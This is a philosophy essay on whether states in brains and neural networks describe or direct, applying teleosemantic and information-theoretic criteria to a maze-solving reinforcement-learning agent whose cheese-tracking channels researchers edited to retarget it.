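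Chen combines both kinds of signal in one game by giving each message two parts. One part indicates a fact about the world, and the other marks whether that fact alone determines what the receiver should do. If it doesn't, the receiver must also use a second fact, which the sender can't see. This second fact reverses the correct act exactly half the time, as in the bottom row of the table. Two messages can therefore indicate the same fact but differ in whether they describe or direct, much like "the door is closed" and "close the door".

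Simulated players can learn to use messages in this way, but they don't have to. In Chen's simulations, about two-thirds of the players who learned to always choose the right act used messages whose parts did not each correspond to one fact. So a learner can perform perfectly without developing a separate marker for instructions. Chen also accepts that someone could interpret the marker as describing one more fact about the world, which would make every message in the game a description.

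Classifying a state by its connection to behaviour often gives the same result as Shea's criterion. For example, some cells in the visual system respond to the direction of a surface's motion. Shea says their activity would have directive content if it directly drove a reaching movement in the same direction. But in humans, what someone does about the motion probably depends heavily on the context, so he thinks the activity has only descriptive content.

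He doesn't want to base the distinction on these connections because they would misclassify the arm-raising command. The command is closely connected to what the arm does and isn't tied to any particular stimulus, so by this measure it would look like a pure instruction, even though the balancing system also relies on it as a fact.

Signalling games can also apply to signals inside a single organism. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, use one to argue that the content of pain is mostly directive. *Pain experiences and their link to action* (2020) questions how closely pain is connected to specific types of action, and argues that imperative theorists can't find a content that meets their own standards. How close the connection looks depends on how we describe the action. Someone with a sprained ankle may limp, sit down or ask for a lift, so the pain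 doesn't determine which movement they make. If we describe all of these as protecting the ankle, the connection looks much closer.

### When is a state only a trigger?

The philosopher William Ramsey argues that before asking what a state represents, we should ask what job it does that makes it a representation at all. In his view, reliably responding to something is not enough. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we don't say its job is to represent them. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, applies the same reasoning to states that shape behaviour. If a state reliably brings about one specific behaviour and does nothing more, she calls it a trigger and denies that it represents anything to be done.

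Ward takes one example, the heart, from the philosopher Carolyn Price. The heart's contractions make the blood distribute oxygen and nutrients, but it would be strange to say that they represent a command to distribute them. Ward says the same of a motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle becomes more likely to contract. Describing the causes explains this completely, and saying that the firing means "contract" adds nothing.

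A state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead it to grasp an object. The monkey may use different fingers or move its arm along a different path, depending on where its hand starts and whether the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped, but it ends up holding the object. Ward thinks we are justified in attributing directive content to the state because that content explains why the outcome stays the same. The same is true on a larger scale of someone's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which they might carry out by going to a shop, to a neighbour or into the garden.

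On her account, a state that shapes behaviour is a directive representation if and only if it can make a specific causal contribution to an outcome through different behaviours. A contribution is specific if small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. This excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep someone upright while they throw a ball. These states help with nearly every other action too, so they don't represent "throw the ball".

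The state also needs only the ability to work through different behaviours. A grasping state that has always produced the same movement still represents grasping if it would have produced a different one after the loss of a finger, or with an obstacle in the way. A researcher who has seen only one behaviour would therefore have to test the state, for example by adding an obstacle, before concluding that it is a trigger.

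### Ward's disagreement with Price

Price had also connected directive content with flexibility in a 2001 book, but it isn't clear exactly how. On one reading that Ward considers, a system has directive content if it selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes, so we have to mention their goal to explain why the movement was appropriate. We don't need to mention a goal for the heart, because the movement of the blood always has the same function.

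Ward objects that this makes representation depend too little on what happens inside the system. A bacterium may whip its flagellum, the thread that propels it, to escape danger, find food or move towards light. The same movement then serves different functions, but this alone can't show that the bacterium represents goals, because its internal workings might be extremely simple.

Price may also have meant that different internal states have to produce the movement on these different occasions. This avoids the problem with the bacterium, but Ward doesn't see why it should matter to one state whether other states can cause the same movement. She also rejects Price's treatment of a navigation system that always guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate. Price holds that there is no goal to represent here, because the movements always have the same function. Ward replies that if one state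 makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is in the air, the content "return to the birthplace" helps to explain how it gets home. (Both count the honeybee's dance as directive, but Ward does so because one dance can lead bees to the same place by different flights in different winds.)

Ward adds that some of Price's remarks suggest a view very like her own. Shea reads Price this way and objects that, if directive content requires a range of behaviours, the motor programs that produce individual movements may have none. They needn't have descriptive content either, and an explanation that mentions only representations would then leave out an important part of how the animal acts.

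This objection applies to Ward too, but she and Shea disagree about where flexibility is required. Shea requires the system as a whole to produce its successful outcomes robustly, but not every state that contributes to them has to be flexible. An animal might represent "get sugar" and then "move the right hand to this position". For Shea, both can be directive, even if the hand command can produce its effect in only one way. In that case, Ward would count the hand command as a trigger. She accepts that scientists would have to stop calling many states representations, and thinks this would be an improvement because they use the word too freely.

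If the arm-raising command always produced the same contractions, it would direct nothing on Ward's view. The balancing system would still rely on the arm's going up, so the command might describe the movement without directing it. This result is odd but consistent, since her criterion is only for directive content. It suggests that being a trigger for one mechanism doesn't determine what a state represents for another.

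### How finely can we divide behaviour?

The most serious problem for Ward is that we can divide behaviours as finely as we like. A motoneuron connects to its muscle at several junctions and can make the muscle contract by releasing its chemical signal at different ones. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If we treat these as different behaviours, both the motoneuron and the heart have several ways to produce the same outcome, so both count as representations after all. Ward points out that theories of perception have the same problem. Many require that a perceptual state can occur in response to different stimuli, but an object one millimetre farther away is strictly a different stimulus.

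Ward sketches two replies without fully committing to either. Whether two behaviours count as different could depend on the purpose of the explanation, since scientists rarely have reason to care which junction released the signal. But then a state would represent something only relative to an explanation, and the motoneuron might be a representation in an unusual study where the junction mattered. Alternatively, two behaviours could count as different only if the mechanism that uses the state treats them as different. This looks less dependent on our interests, but she worries that it might be circular, or might just replace the problem with one about how to divide up functions.

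It may help to ask whether the differences between behaviours compensate for anything. The monkey changes its grip because its usual grip would drop a slippery object. Releasing the signal at one junction rather than another normally doesn't compensate for any such obstacle. The heart is a harder case, because it beats faster when the body needs more oxygen. But that adjustment comes largely from nerves and hormones acting on the heart, and a given contraction does not itself select among different ways of supplying the body. Looking for compensation fits Ward's emphasis on adjustments that keep an outcome constant, and experimenters can test for it, though some cases will be borderline.

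### Separating the outcome from the behaviour

Ward's criterion seems to contradict the view that a state is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. A motoneuron would be an excellent example of directive content on that view, but it has none by her criterion. Ward replies that the signalling theorists assume a signal is a representation and ask whether it describes or directs, whereas she asks what makes it a representation. A tight connection to behaviour can't be enough for that, because the heart would then count as representing instructions to the blood.

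She also suggests that the two views can agree if the tight connection is to an outcome rather than to the behaviour that produces it. Suppose an animal has a state that specifies either a northern or a southern food bowl, each equally often. The animal starts facing north or south at random, so it sometimes has to turn round. By the same measure as before, the state carries no information about whether the animal will turn, but 1 bit about which bowl it will reach. The state therefore looks like a pure description when we measure its connection to turning, but like an instruction when we measure its connection to the bowl reached.

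The call about the flock also carried no information about the act when the receiver had young half the time. The call then did not reliably lead the receiver to any one bank, so there was no obvious outcome to put in place of the act. Every call could be said to lead the receiver to wherever it was better off, but that outcome is the same for both calls, so a call has no uncertainty to reduce and carries 0 bits about it. Ward's requirement that the contribution be specific excludes this outcome for much the same reason, as does the earlier suggestion that a directive state guides its user towards an outcome specific to that state.

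The definition of mutual information still lets us make the call look like an instruction by describing the outcome as "the receiver flies left if it has no young and right if it does", which the "left" call always ensures. This is a tidier version of the disjunctions in Artiga's argument. Shea's criterion gives us a reason to reject it. The call helps the receiver because it is accurate about where the flock is, and we can explain both flights by combining that fact with what the receiver needs. Saying that the call also has the function of producing the whole conditional pattern adds nothing to the explanation. So measurements of information can show how a state varies with an outcome, but we need an explanation of the system's success to decide which outcomes are candidates for its content.

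Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, raises the problem that a state that leads to an action might describe the action's value rather than direct the action, and this can be unclear even when the behaviour and the outcome are both clear. On his account, as Ward quotes it, directive representations tell the systems that use them what to do, and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Suppose a state always becomes active before a rat presses a lever. It might be an instruction to press the lever, or it might represent pressing the lever as having a high value, with some later mechanism choosing the action with the highest value. Butlin compares a Liberal View of directive content, which one might take as the default, with a Strict View. He finds the arguments for the Liberal View less conclusive than they first appear and thinks there is much to be said for the Strict View. Ward places him among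 the philosophers who tie directive content closely to behaviour.

A tight link would help if the rat had several options. The rat would press the lever only when no other option had a higher value, so the state representing the lever's value would carry less information about the action than the final motor command. Shea discusses a similar system, which accumulates evidence about how likely each available action is to bring a reward. He attributes directive content only to its outputs, which select an action.

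But competition between states doesn't by itself show that they describe values, because, as Shea notes, desires can also differ in strength and compete for control of what someone does. We also can't tell by checking whether the state gets weaker after a disappointing reward. The learning process might be correcting a false estimate of the lever's value, or it might be weakening an instruction that the rat carried out perfectly but that brought little reward.

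It would be more informative to find out whether the rat uses the state for anything besides choosing the lever. Suppose it also uses the state to decide how long to wait for the food. Waiting a long time makes sense only if the food is likely to come, so the accuracy of the estimate would help explain the rat's success in a way other than through its effect on the lever press. The state would then have descriptive content, as the arm-raising command does for the balancing system, whether or not it also directed the press.

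## Does training give a network's features functions?

A system's success can explain the content of its states only if something determines which of its outcomes count as successes. For animals, survival and reproduction can do this. A network has no offspring or needs, so the obvious candidate is its training, in which a program changed the network's weights (the parameters that govern its arithmetic) according to the results they gave. Teleological theories usually derive functions from natural selection or "some other similar process" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so the dispute is over whether training is similar enough. Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce error or increase reward.

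### Learning as a source of functions

In Shea's theory, functions can come from evolution, an organism's own survival or learning from feedback. For example, an animal may learn to keep reaching to the right because doing so brought it peanuts. The reward needn't benefit the learner. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its brain acquires a new function, even though the stimulation doesn't help it survive or breed. So the fact that a network doesn't benefit from its reward doesn't rule out its features getting functions from training.

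Shea limits the list to these three processes because a broader definition would count some effects as functions when they aren't. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning them isn't the leak's function. A network that reaches the cheese from many positions, in mazes it has never encountered, would also meet his requirement that the system can produce the outcome in a range of circumstances.

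Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) applies the same idea to artificial systems. One example is AlexNet, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training adjusted the network's weights to bring its output for each image closer to the correct label. If a pattern of activations correlates with pandas, training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern causes the output "panda". Butlin holds that if training stabilises a feature because of an effect it has, the feature's function is to produce that effect.

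He doesn't think this gives AlexNet a goal, any more than the heart has one. For a system to have a goal, its learning process has to take account of how its outputs change its later inputs. Reinforcement learning does this. A network trained on Atari games can learn to make a move that scores nothing but leads to a position from which it can score, because the learning method passes credit back along the sequence of actions. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives only the correct output for the present input.

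Suppose a programmer records every move of a trained maze agent and uses supervised learning to make a second network copy them. The two might behave identically, but Butlin denies that the second has goals, because its training took no account of where a move led. Its features would still have functions on his account, but they would contribute to a different kind of success, namely matching the first agent's moves. If the first agent once took a wrong turn, the second network would succeed by taking the same wrong turn.

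Language models provide a clearer case. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict the next word still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because its training favoured probable text. If people had further trained it by rating its answers for honesty and helpfulness, "Warsaw" would be a failure. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the two kinds of training. So we can't infer a feature's function from the network's behaviour alone, because the function also depends on what the feedback was sensitive to.

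### Is training really a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training keeps weights that reduce error much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. Unlike random mutation, gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower error. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because training and natural selection both create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

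Randomness does seem beside the point. A more important difference is that natural selection favours variants that have already done well, whereas gradient descent calculates from the old weights which small change should help, and adopts the new weights before anyone has tried them. There need never have been a population of competing networks, but Shea's account doesn't require one. It requires that the past results of a disposition explain why the system has it now. In reinforcement learning, the mouse's move meets this requirement, because the mouse actually made the move and the reward that followed made the program raise its probability. Whether a feature inside the network also has such a history depends on whether the feature's own effects helped determine how training changed it.

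Some philosophers would say that any function the feature has comes from people. Nanay (2006) describes John Searle's influential argument that a computer's states are about things only because its programmer's thoughts are. But the person who chose to reward the mouse for reaching the cheese didn't design a channel for the cheese's position and may not have expected one to appear. Their choice explains why reaching the cheese counted as success, but the network has the channel because of learning. Similarly, an experimenter who rewards a rat with sugar doesn't thereby decide what the rat's brain states represent.

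Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports Justin Garson's objection that Millikan's own theory can't give functions to behaviour an animal learns through reward. One reply is that learned states inherit functions from the mechanism that produced them, as a chameleon's new colour pattern does. Shea points out that functions inherited from a very general learning mechanism can be too vague to be useful, such as the function of tracking something or other that matters. In a network, every feature would inherit much the same function of increasing reward. Shea avoids this by having feedback confer functions directly, which makes them as specific as the outcomes it reinforced.

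*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu 2026) raises a more basic objection, that teleosemantics and its main rivals can't explain how a system first comes to have representations. Wu argues that each relies at some point on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Training clearly produces states that compress regularities in data, but Wu is concerned with something richer, which includes being organised to recognise a mistaken state as a failure. A network whose weights no longer change may lack this, since nothing in it has to respond when the mouse arrives at an empty square. But a chick that runs to a false food call may not register a mistake either. Wu accepts weaker notions of representation as legitimate, so the objection limits what we can infer from a learned function but doesn't show that there isn't one.

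### What a policy-gradient update selects

Policy-gradient methods are a form of reinforcement learning that directly raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Let z be the value of a feature, φ the weights that produce it from the image, and π(a | z) the probability that the later layers give to action a. The advantage A is the amount by which the reward that followed the action exceeded what the program expected. Suppose for simplicity that z is a single number and that φ affects the action only through z. By the chain rule, the change in φ is then

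Δφ = η · A · [∂ log π(a | z) / ∂z] · [∂z / ∂φ],

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. (The method uses the logarithm because the updates then point, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward.)

The last factor concerns the producer and measures how z would respond to a change in the weights. The middle factor concerns the consumer and measures how a change in z would affect the probability of the action the agent took. If the later layers don't use z, the middle factor is zero and reward can't tune the producer through z, however well z tracks the cheese. The feature's effect on behaviour therefore helps cause the changes training makes to it, which is the kind of history that a learned function requires.

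A small example shows how much the producer depends on the consumer. Put the cheese at one end of a corridor, and let x be +1 if it is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The feature is z = ux, and the mouse goes right with probability σ(wz), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 1/2 at zero. The weight u belongs to the producer and w to the consumer. They start at u = 0.2 and w = 0.5. The cheese is on the right, the mouse goes right, and it receives a reward of 1 when the program expected 0.5, so A = 0.5. With η = 1, u goes up by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.475, or about 0.12. (The 0.475 is the probability that the mouse would have gone left.)

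If w had started at −0.5, the same successful move would have lowered u by about 0.13. After many trials u would be negative, and a positive z would go with cheese on the left. So what a positive z comes to indicate about the cheese depends on what the later layers already do with a positive z. Training combines "the cheese is on the right" and "go right" in one state. As long as the mouse always has to go to the cheese, the rewards don't separate the two, so an unvarying task favours this double role.

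We can now add a cue g, which is +1 when the mouse should go to the cheese and −1 when it should avoid it, each half the time. If the later layers can't use the cue, the two kinds of trial push u in opposite directions and the pushes cancel out. But suppose they can combine the cue with the feature, so that the mouse goes right with probability σ(wgz). If w is positive, both kinds of trial push z up when the cheese is on the right, even though the rewarded move is right in one and left in the other. The feature comes to specify where the cheese is but not which way to go, like the call to the bird that has young half the time.

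The derivation doesn't show that every feature trained through reward is directive. The chain rule also applies to AlexNet, with a measure of error in place of the advantage, so the consumer's use of a feature tunes the producer there too. In a maze, the right move depends on the cheese, the walls and the mouse's position. Several layers may work out the move from all three, so a feature that marks the cheese need not specify any particular step. If it directs anything, it more plausibly directs the mouse to a place, and Ward's criterion allows that sort of outcome to stay the same while the behaviour varies.

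### Encoders that learn to predict

Designers can also train the encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into features, without using reward. In one common method, a second network called a decoder reads z and tries to reconstruct the image. If ô is the reconstruction and L measures its error, then

Δφ = −η · [∂L / ∂ô] · [∂ô / ∂z] · [∂z / ∂φ].

No factor here mentions an action or a reward. Training favours a feature that marks the cheese because it helps the decoder to put the cheese in the right place in the reconstruction. One could call the feature an instruction to the decoder to draw cheese there, but following the instruction reduces the error only because the image already shows cheese in that place. The feature therefore gets a descriptive function. (It may not get one at all if the cheese is tiny, since leaving out a few pixels barely increases the error.)

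Suppose a policy then learns from reward to act on z, while the designers stop its updates from reaching the encoder. The policy adapts to the feature without changing it. The feature might still acquire a directive role, because the policy's use of it now helps explain the agent's success. But its descriptive function came first, and a second policy could learn to avoid the cheese using the same encoder.

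To find out which functions a feature could have acquired, we need to know which kinds of feedback reached it. Dreamer 4, a large agent that Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, is an example. It learned to play Minecraft from recordings of people playing. First, an encoder learned to compress the video so that a decoder could restore it, and a second network, the world model, learned to predict how the compressed video would continue after given actions. The designers then trained the world model further while it also learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict reward. Reinforcement learning improved the policy only in the last stage, using sequences that the world model generated, and left the world model unchanged. So imitation and reward prediction helped shape the world model's features, but reward played no part in shaping the encoder's.

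Many agents trained through reward, the maze network among them, have two outputs that read the same features. One is the policy, and the other, the value head, predicts how much reward is still to come. The program uses this prediction to calculate the advantage. If V is the prediction and R the reward that actually followed, the update becomes

Δφ = η · {A · [∂ log π(a | z) / ∂z] + c · (R − V) · [∂V / ∂z]} · [∂z / ∂φ],

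where c sets how much the value head counts. The value head doesn't choose moves. It benefits from information about where the cheese is because cheese that is farther away usually means a later and less valuable reward. Training a shared feature through the value head therefore favours a descriptive role even when the task never varies, much as the balancing system's reliance on the arm-raising command gives that command descriptive content.

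Two facts weaken this support for a descriptive role. The cheese's position predicts reward only because the mouse is likely to go there, so the value head could predict reward equally well from a feature that described where the mouse was heading. The value head also stops affecting the mouse's moves once training ends. On a historical theory, the feature may keep a function it acquired through its use by the value head, but an experimenter who looked only at the mouse's route wouldn't detect that function.

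### Chance, copies and by-products

If functions depend on history, two identical networks could differ in whether their features have functions. Donald Davidson raised this problem for people by imagining that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a man. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) think this "Swampman" is especially relevant to AI because it raises the question of whether content needs a particular origin or could come from learning or design. The equivalent for a network would be someone filling in millions of weights at random and happening to get a perfect copy of the maze solver.

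Shea accepts that a swamp creature's states have no content at first. He imagines two accidental monkeys, one of which reaches for the grapes it sees while the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, neither is making a mistake. After they have lived for a while, only the first monkey's way of reaching has fed it and been reinforced, which gives it a standard by which it can miss. The random network couldn't acquire such a standard if its weights stayed fixed, because it wouldn't learn and isn't an organism that has to eat. But if a researcher generated many random networks and kept one because it solved mazes, that choice would be a form of selection. *Selection is Inescapable* suggests that such a choice could give an artefact's parts functions directly, or that the parts could derive functions from the designer's intentions.

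Clamping or resampling a channel would have exactly the same effect in the random network as in its trained twin, so on the historical theory no such experiment can establish by itself that a feature has a function. People who find it obvious that the two channels mean the same thing will take this as a reason to reject the theory. The problem is small in practice, because nobody gets a working maze solver by chance and developers can keep a complete record of how they trained one.

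Copied weights are a more common case. Butlin says his claims are about particular implementations of an algorithm, and Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, likewise distinguish the abstract mathematical structure of a network from the physical thing that people use. If someone downloads trained weights onto a new machine, the new machine has never learned anything. But it has those weights because they, or earlier versions of them, brought rewards on another machine, just as a newborn's heart has its structure because of what its ancestors' hearts did. The random network has no such connection to past success. Butlin also holds that a system remains an agent after it stops learning, because past learning still explains its outputs, and the same reason applies to a copy. If copying removed functions, almost no network that researchers study would have any, since they usually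 work on weights that someone has saved and reloaded.

By-products are harder to deal with, because training can produce a feature without having favoured anything the feature does. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished "selection of", which concerns the effects of a selection process, from "selection for", which concerns its causes, as *Does teleology hang on in Venice* explains. Suppose the later layers ignore z, but some of the weights that produce it also produce another feature that the policy uses. Training will adjust those weights for their effect on the other feature, and this will change z too. z may come to track the cheese closely enough for a probe to find it easily, and still have no function. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and other properties grows with the size of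 the model. Ablation can identify by-products that no later layer uses.

Knowing that a network uses a feature doesn't settle the feature's function if the feature correlates with two things at once. In some language models, for example, the activations for colour words resemble one another in roughly the same pattern as the colours do. That pattern might also match how people use those words in text, and this second match might explain the model's success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* proposes changing the activations to fit one pattern better and the other worse, and measuring which change affects performance more.

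A maze agent would raise the same question if the cheese had always been in the same part of the maze during training. A feature that marked the cheese and one that marked that part of the maze could have led to almost the same rewards. Shea's treatment of frogs suggests that the agent as a whole would fail if it reached the usual place and found no cheese. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the habit has lasted because those things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches something else has failed. Similarly, the agent's rewards came from reaching the cheese. To find out whether the feature marks the cheese or the place, though, we would have to move the cheese.

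## Does a maze-solving network's target-tracking channel describe, direct or do both?

Mini and colleagues moved the cheese. They chose one of fifteen maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with a different limit on how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner. For this network, the training program always put the cheese on a random open square in the top-right 5 by 5 region. The mouse started at the bottom left and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the attempt. Over 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, the network learned to reach the cheese almost every time.

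When the researchers then put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. Several channels halfway through the network marked the cheese's position wherever it was, even though the mouse didn't always go there. So these channels mark the cheese, not the region where it used to be.

### When does the mouse go to the cheese?

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call a decision square. In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so there is no decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

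A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and path distances from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese made a difference even after the researchers had allowed for the length of the path. This is odd, because only the length of the path affects how soon the mouse can earn its reward. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese, but in another it wouldn't make a two-square detour for cheese that was farther from the corner.

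Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one prevails. They don't think "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" are its only goals, because in some mazes the mouse settles well short of the corner.

### Changing the channels

The researchers inspected all 128 channels at one layer and picked out eleven that visibly tracked the cheese. They had noticed channel 55 first. Its activations are about 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly slightly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves left when the cheese does. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less inclined to seek cheese, and the researchers saw no other effect on its behaviour.

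Mini and colleagues tested whether the eleven channels affect behaviour through the cheese's position by replacing the activations of all eleven at once, in 200 mazes, with activations from another maze. The most probable move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The 40% is not a success rate for redirecting the mouse, because the best move stays the same if the new position is down the same branch as the old one or if the mouse was heading for the corner anyway. The 11% is harder to explain if the channels carry only the cheese's position. They may also carry some information about the walls, as Mini and colleagues suggest, or the replacement activations may fit badly with the 117 channels left in place, which would sometimes change the move when the decision is close.

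In a post that preceded the paper, Mini and colleagues reported a less favourable measure, the average change in the mouse's action probabilities over every square of 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was somewhere else, as the hypothesis predicts. But the difference is small, and Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had expected a stronger result. Averaging over all squares probably obscures much of the effect, because in most corridors the mouse has only one sensible way to go. The cheese's position should matter most at the decision square, so the 40% and 11% figures are more informative than the average.

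In their best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues clamped one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, at +5.5, roughly nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit worked best for places near the path from the bottom-left to the top-right corner and less well farther away, much as the unedited network is less likely to pursue cheese far from the top-right corner. One author guessed, without calculating it, that editing all eleven channels in the largest mazes would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

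For a more systematic measure, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves on the direct path to a square, their measure is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a value of +1.0 in each. These numbers look higher than they are. On a ten-step path with a value of 0.647, the mouse would make all ten moves without a pause or a wrong turn only about 1.3% of the time. With 0.695 it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive by a less direct route, which the measure ignores.

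Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that some of the network's cheese-seeking doesn't pass through the eleven channels. The unusual values in the edits may also explain part of the gap.

The researchers also edited every channel at the layer together. They recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the branch towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

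Adding the vector had almost no effect, although it should have made the mouse keener if, as they first guessed, the vector held a general motivation to get cheese. A vector from one maze also usually failed in another unless the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Peli Grietzer, a co-author, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at that particular place. Adding it would then only indicate cheese again where the network had already detected some. In some mazes, the edited network behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, though in others its behavior differed.

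These results count against a drive that is not tied to any location. They fit both a description of where the cheese is and an instruction to go there, since either would be useless in a maze with the cheese elsewhere.

### Belief or motivation?

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their post asked why they didn't simply say that the channel encoded the agent's belief about where the cheese was. The commenter argued that moving the cheese should obviously change the agent's model of the cheese's location.

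One of the authors replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would be part of retargeting its motivation. By "motivation" this author meant the whole part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a target, which is the cheese when there is any. The author added that any motivation must be made of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. Finding that one component only represents the cheese's location therefore would not show that the motivation is somewhere else.

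Calling the whole circuit a motivation is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't settle what channel 55 contributes. A circuit that seeks cheese can contain a component that only describes where the cheese is, just as a person's plan to fetch an umbrella depends on a belief that it's in the closet. The reader's argument isn't decisive either, because a state that changes when the cheese moves could be a belief or a pushmi-pullyu representation like the bee's dance.

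Grietzer gave a different reason for talking of motivation. Several channels mark the cheese's position, but each seems to start a computation that favours pursuing the cheese under slightly different conditions. He compared the channels to perceptual gates. For example, clamping an activation in channel 88 has much the same effect as clamping one in channel 55, while the effect of clamping one in channel 42 seems confined to certain parts of the maze. The later layers also seem to use channels 42 and 55 differently, according to an analysis of how individual activations influence the output.

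This is a better argument because it concerns what the rest of the network does with each channel. If the channels were copies of one general-purpose belief, we might expect any copy to be usable for any purpose. Separate markers that prompt the same pursuit, each in its own circumstances, look more like several hens' calls. But the evidence comes from a few channels in a few mazes, and different later circuits could read the same fact from different places.

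The reader agreed that motivations must reduce to simpler operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, the same change to its model of the world could lead to very different behaviour depending on the plan. The reader would use the word "values" only for parts that, when modified, reliably changed what kind of thing the agent did, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The author accepted this and said that controlling advanced systems this way wasn't the main aim of the work.

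The distinction is more than a choice of words, because a description should have different effects when the agent has different goals, whereas an instruction should keep leading to the outcome it specifies. This is hard to check in the maze network, because all anyone has seen it do with the cheese's position is go there or fail to.

### Applying the criteria

On Millikan's account, the producer would be the layers that compute the channel, and the consumer would be the layers that turn its activations into a move. During training, the mouse succeeded when the cheese was at the position the channel marked and the later layers brought the mouse there. If training can give features functions, the channel then describes the cheese as being at that position and directs the mouse to it. A different mark changes both the description and the instruction, as a different bee dance does. All the rewards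 came from cheese in the 5 by 5 region, so a mark at the left edge has no history of success. But the network applies the same filters at every position, so it produces the new mark by its usual rule. For the same reason, Millikan gave a function to a dance that no bee had performed before.

It is less clear that the channel meets Bauer's stricter reading of Millikan, on which no part of the system may use the description without the instruction. When the cheese is far from the corner and the mouse passes it by, the later layers may be using the cheese's position as information that doesn't warrant a move toward it, or they may be responding to an instruction that is outweighed by a stronger influence on the move. We had the same difficulty with the bees that don't respond to a dance indicating nectar over water. The value head could settle the question, because it predicts reward without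 choosing moves. If it uses the channel to do this, the channel is pushmi-pullyu only in Shea's looser sense.

The channel fits Shea's definition of descriptive content well. The cheese is in place before the mouse moves, so its position helps explain the mouse's success without the channel having caused that position. The resampling results support this, because they show that the channels affect the decision mostly through the information they carry about that position.

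For the channel to have directive content as well, its bringing the mouse to the marked place must be part of the explanation. The clamping results show that it often has this effect, but Shea wouldn't accept the effect alone as sufficient, because it matters how the later layers use the mark. If they compare it with the mouse's own position and reduce the difference, as in his imagined case of the place cells, then the mark is a target and the channel directs. If they use it to estimate how good each available move would be, the channel only describes, and something later in the network directs. Mini and colleagues wrote in their post that they did not yet understand in any depth how the rest of the network uses these channels. So on Shea's criterion we have good grounds for the descriptive content, but whether there is also directive content depends on a mechanism that their experiments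 didn't reveal.

The signalling measures classify the channel differently depending on the range of mazes and on what we count as the act. The channel carries a lot of information about the cheese's position. On its own it carries much less about the mouse's next move, because the right move also depends on the walls and on where the mouse is. If the act is the next move, the channel therefore looks like a description. Lewis's test gives the same result, since the later layers still have to work out a route. If the act is the mouse's destination, the result depends on the mazes. At the end of training the mouse almost always finished at the marked position, so the channel carried about as much information about the destination as about the cheese, and Lewis would have called it neutral. With the same network parameters but cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse often finishes elsewhere, and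 the channel again looks more like a description.

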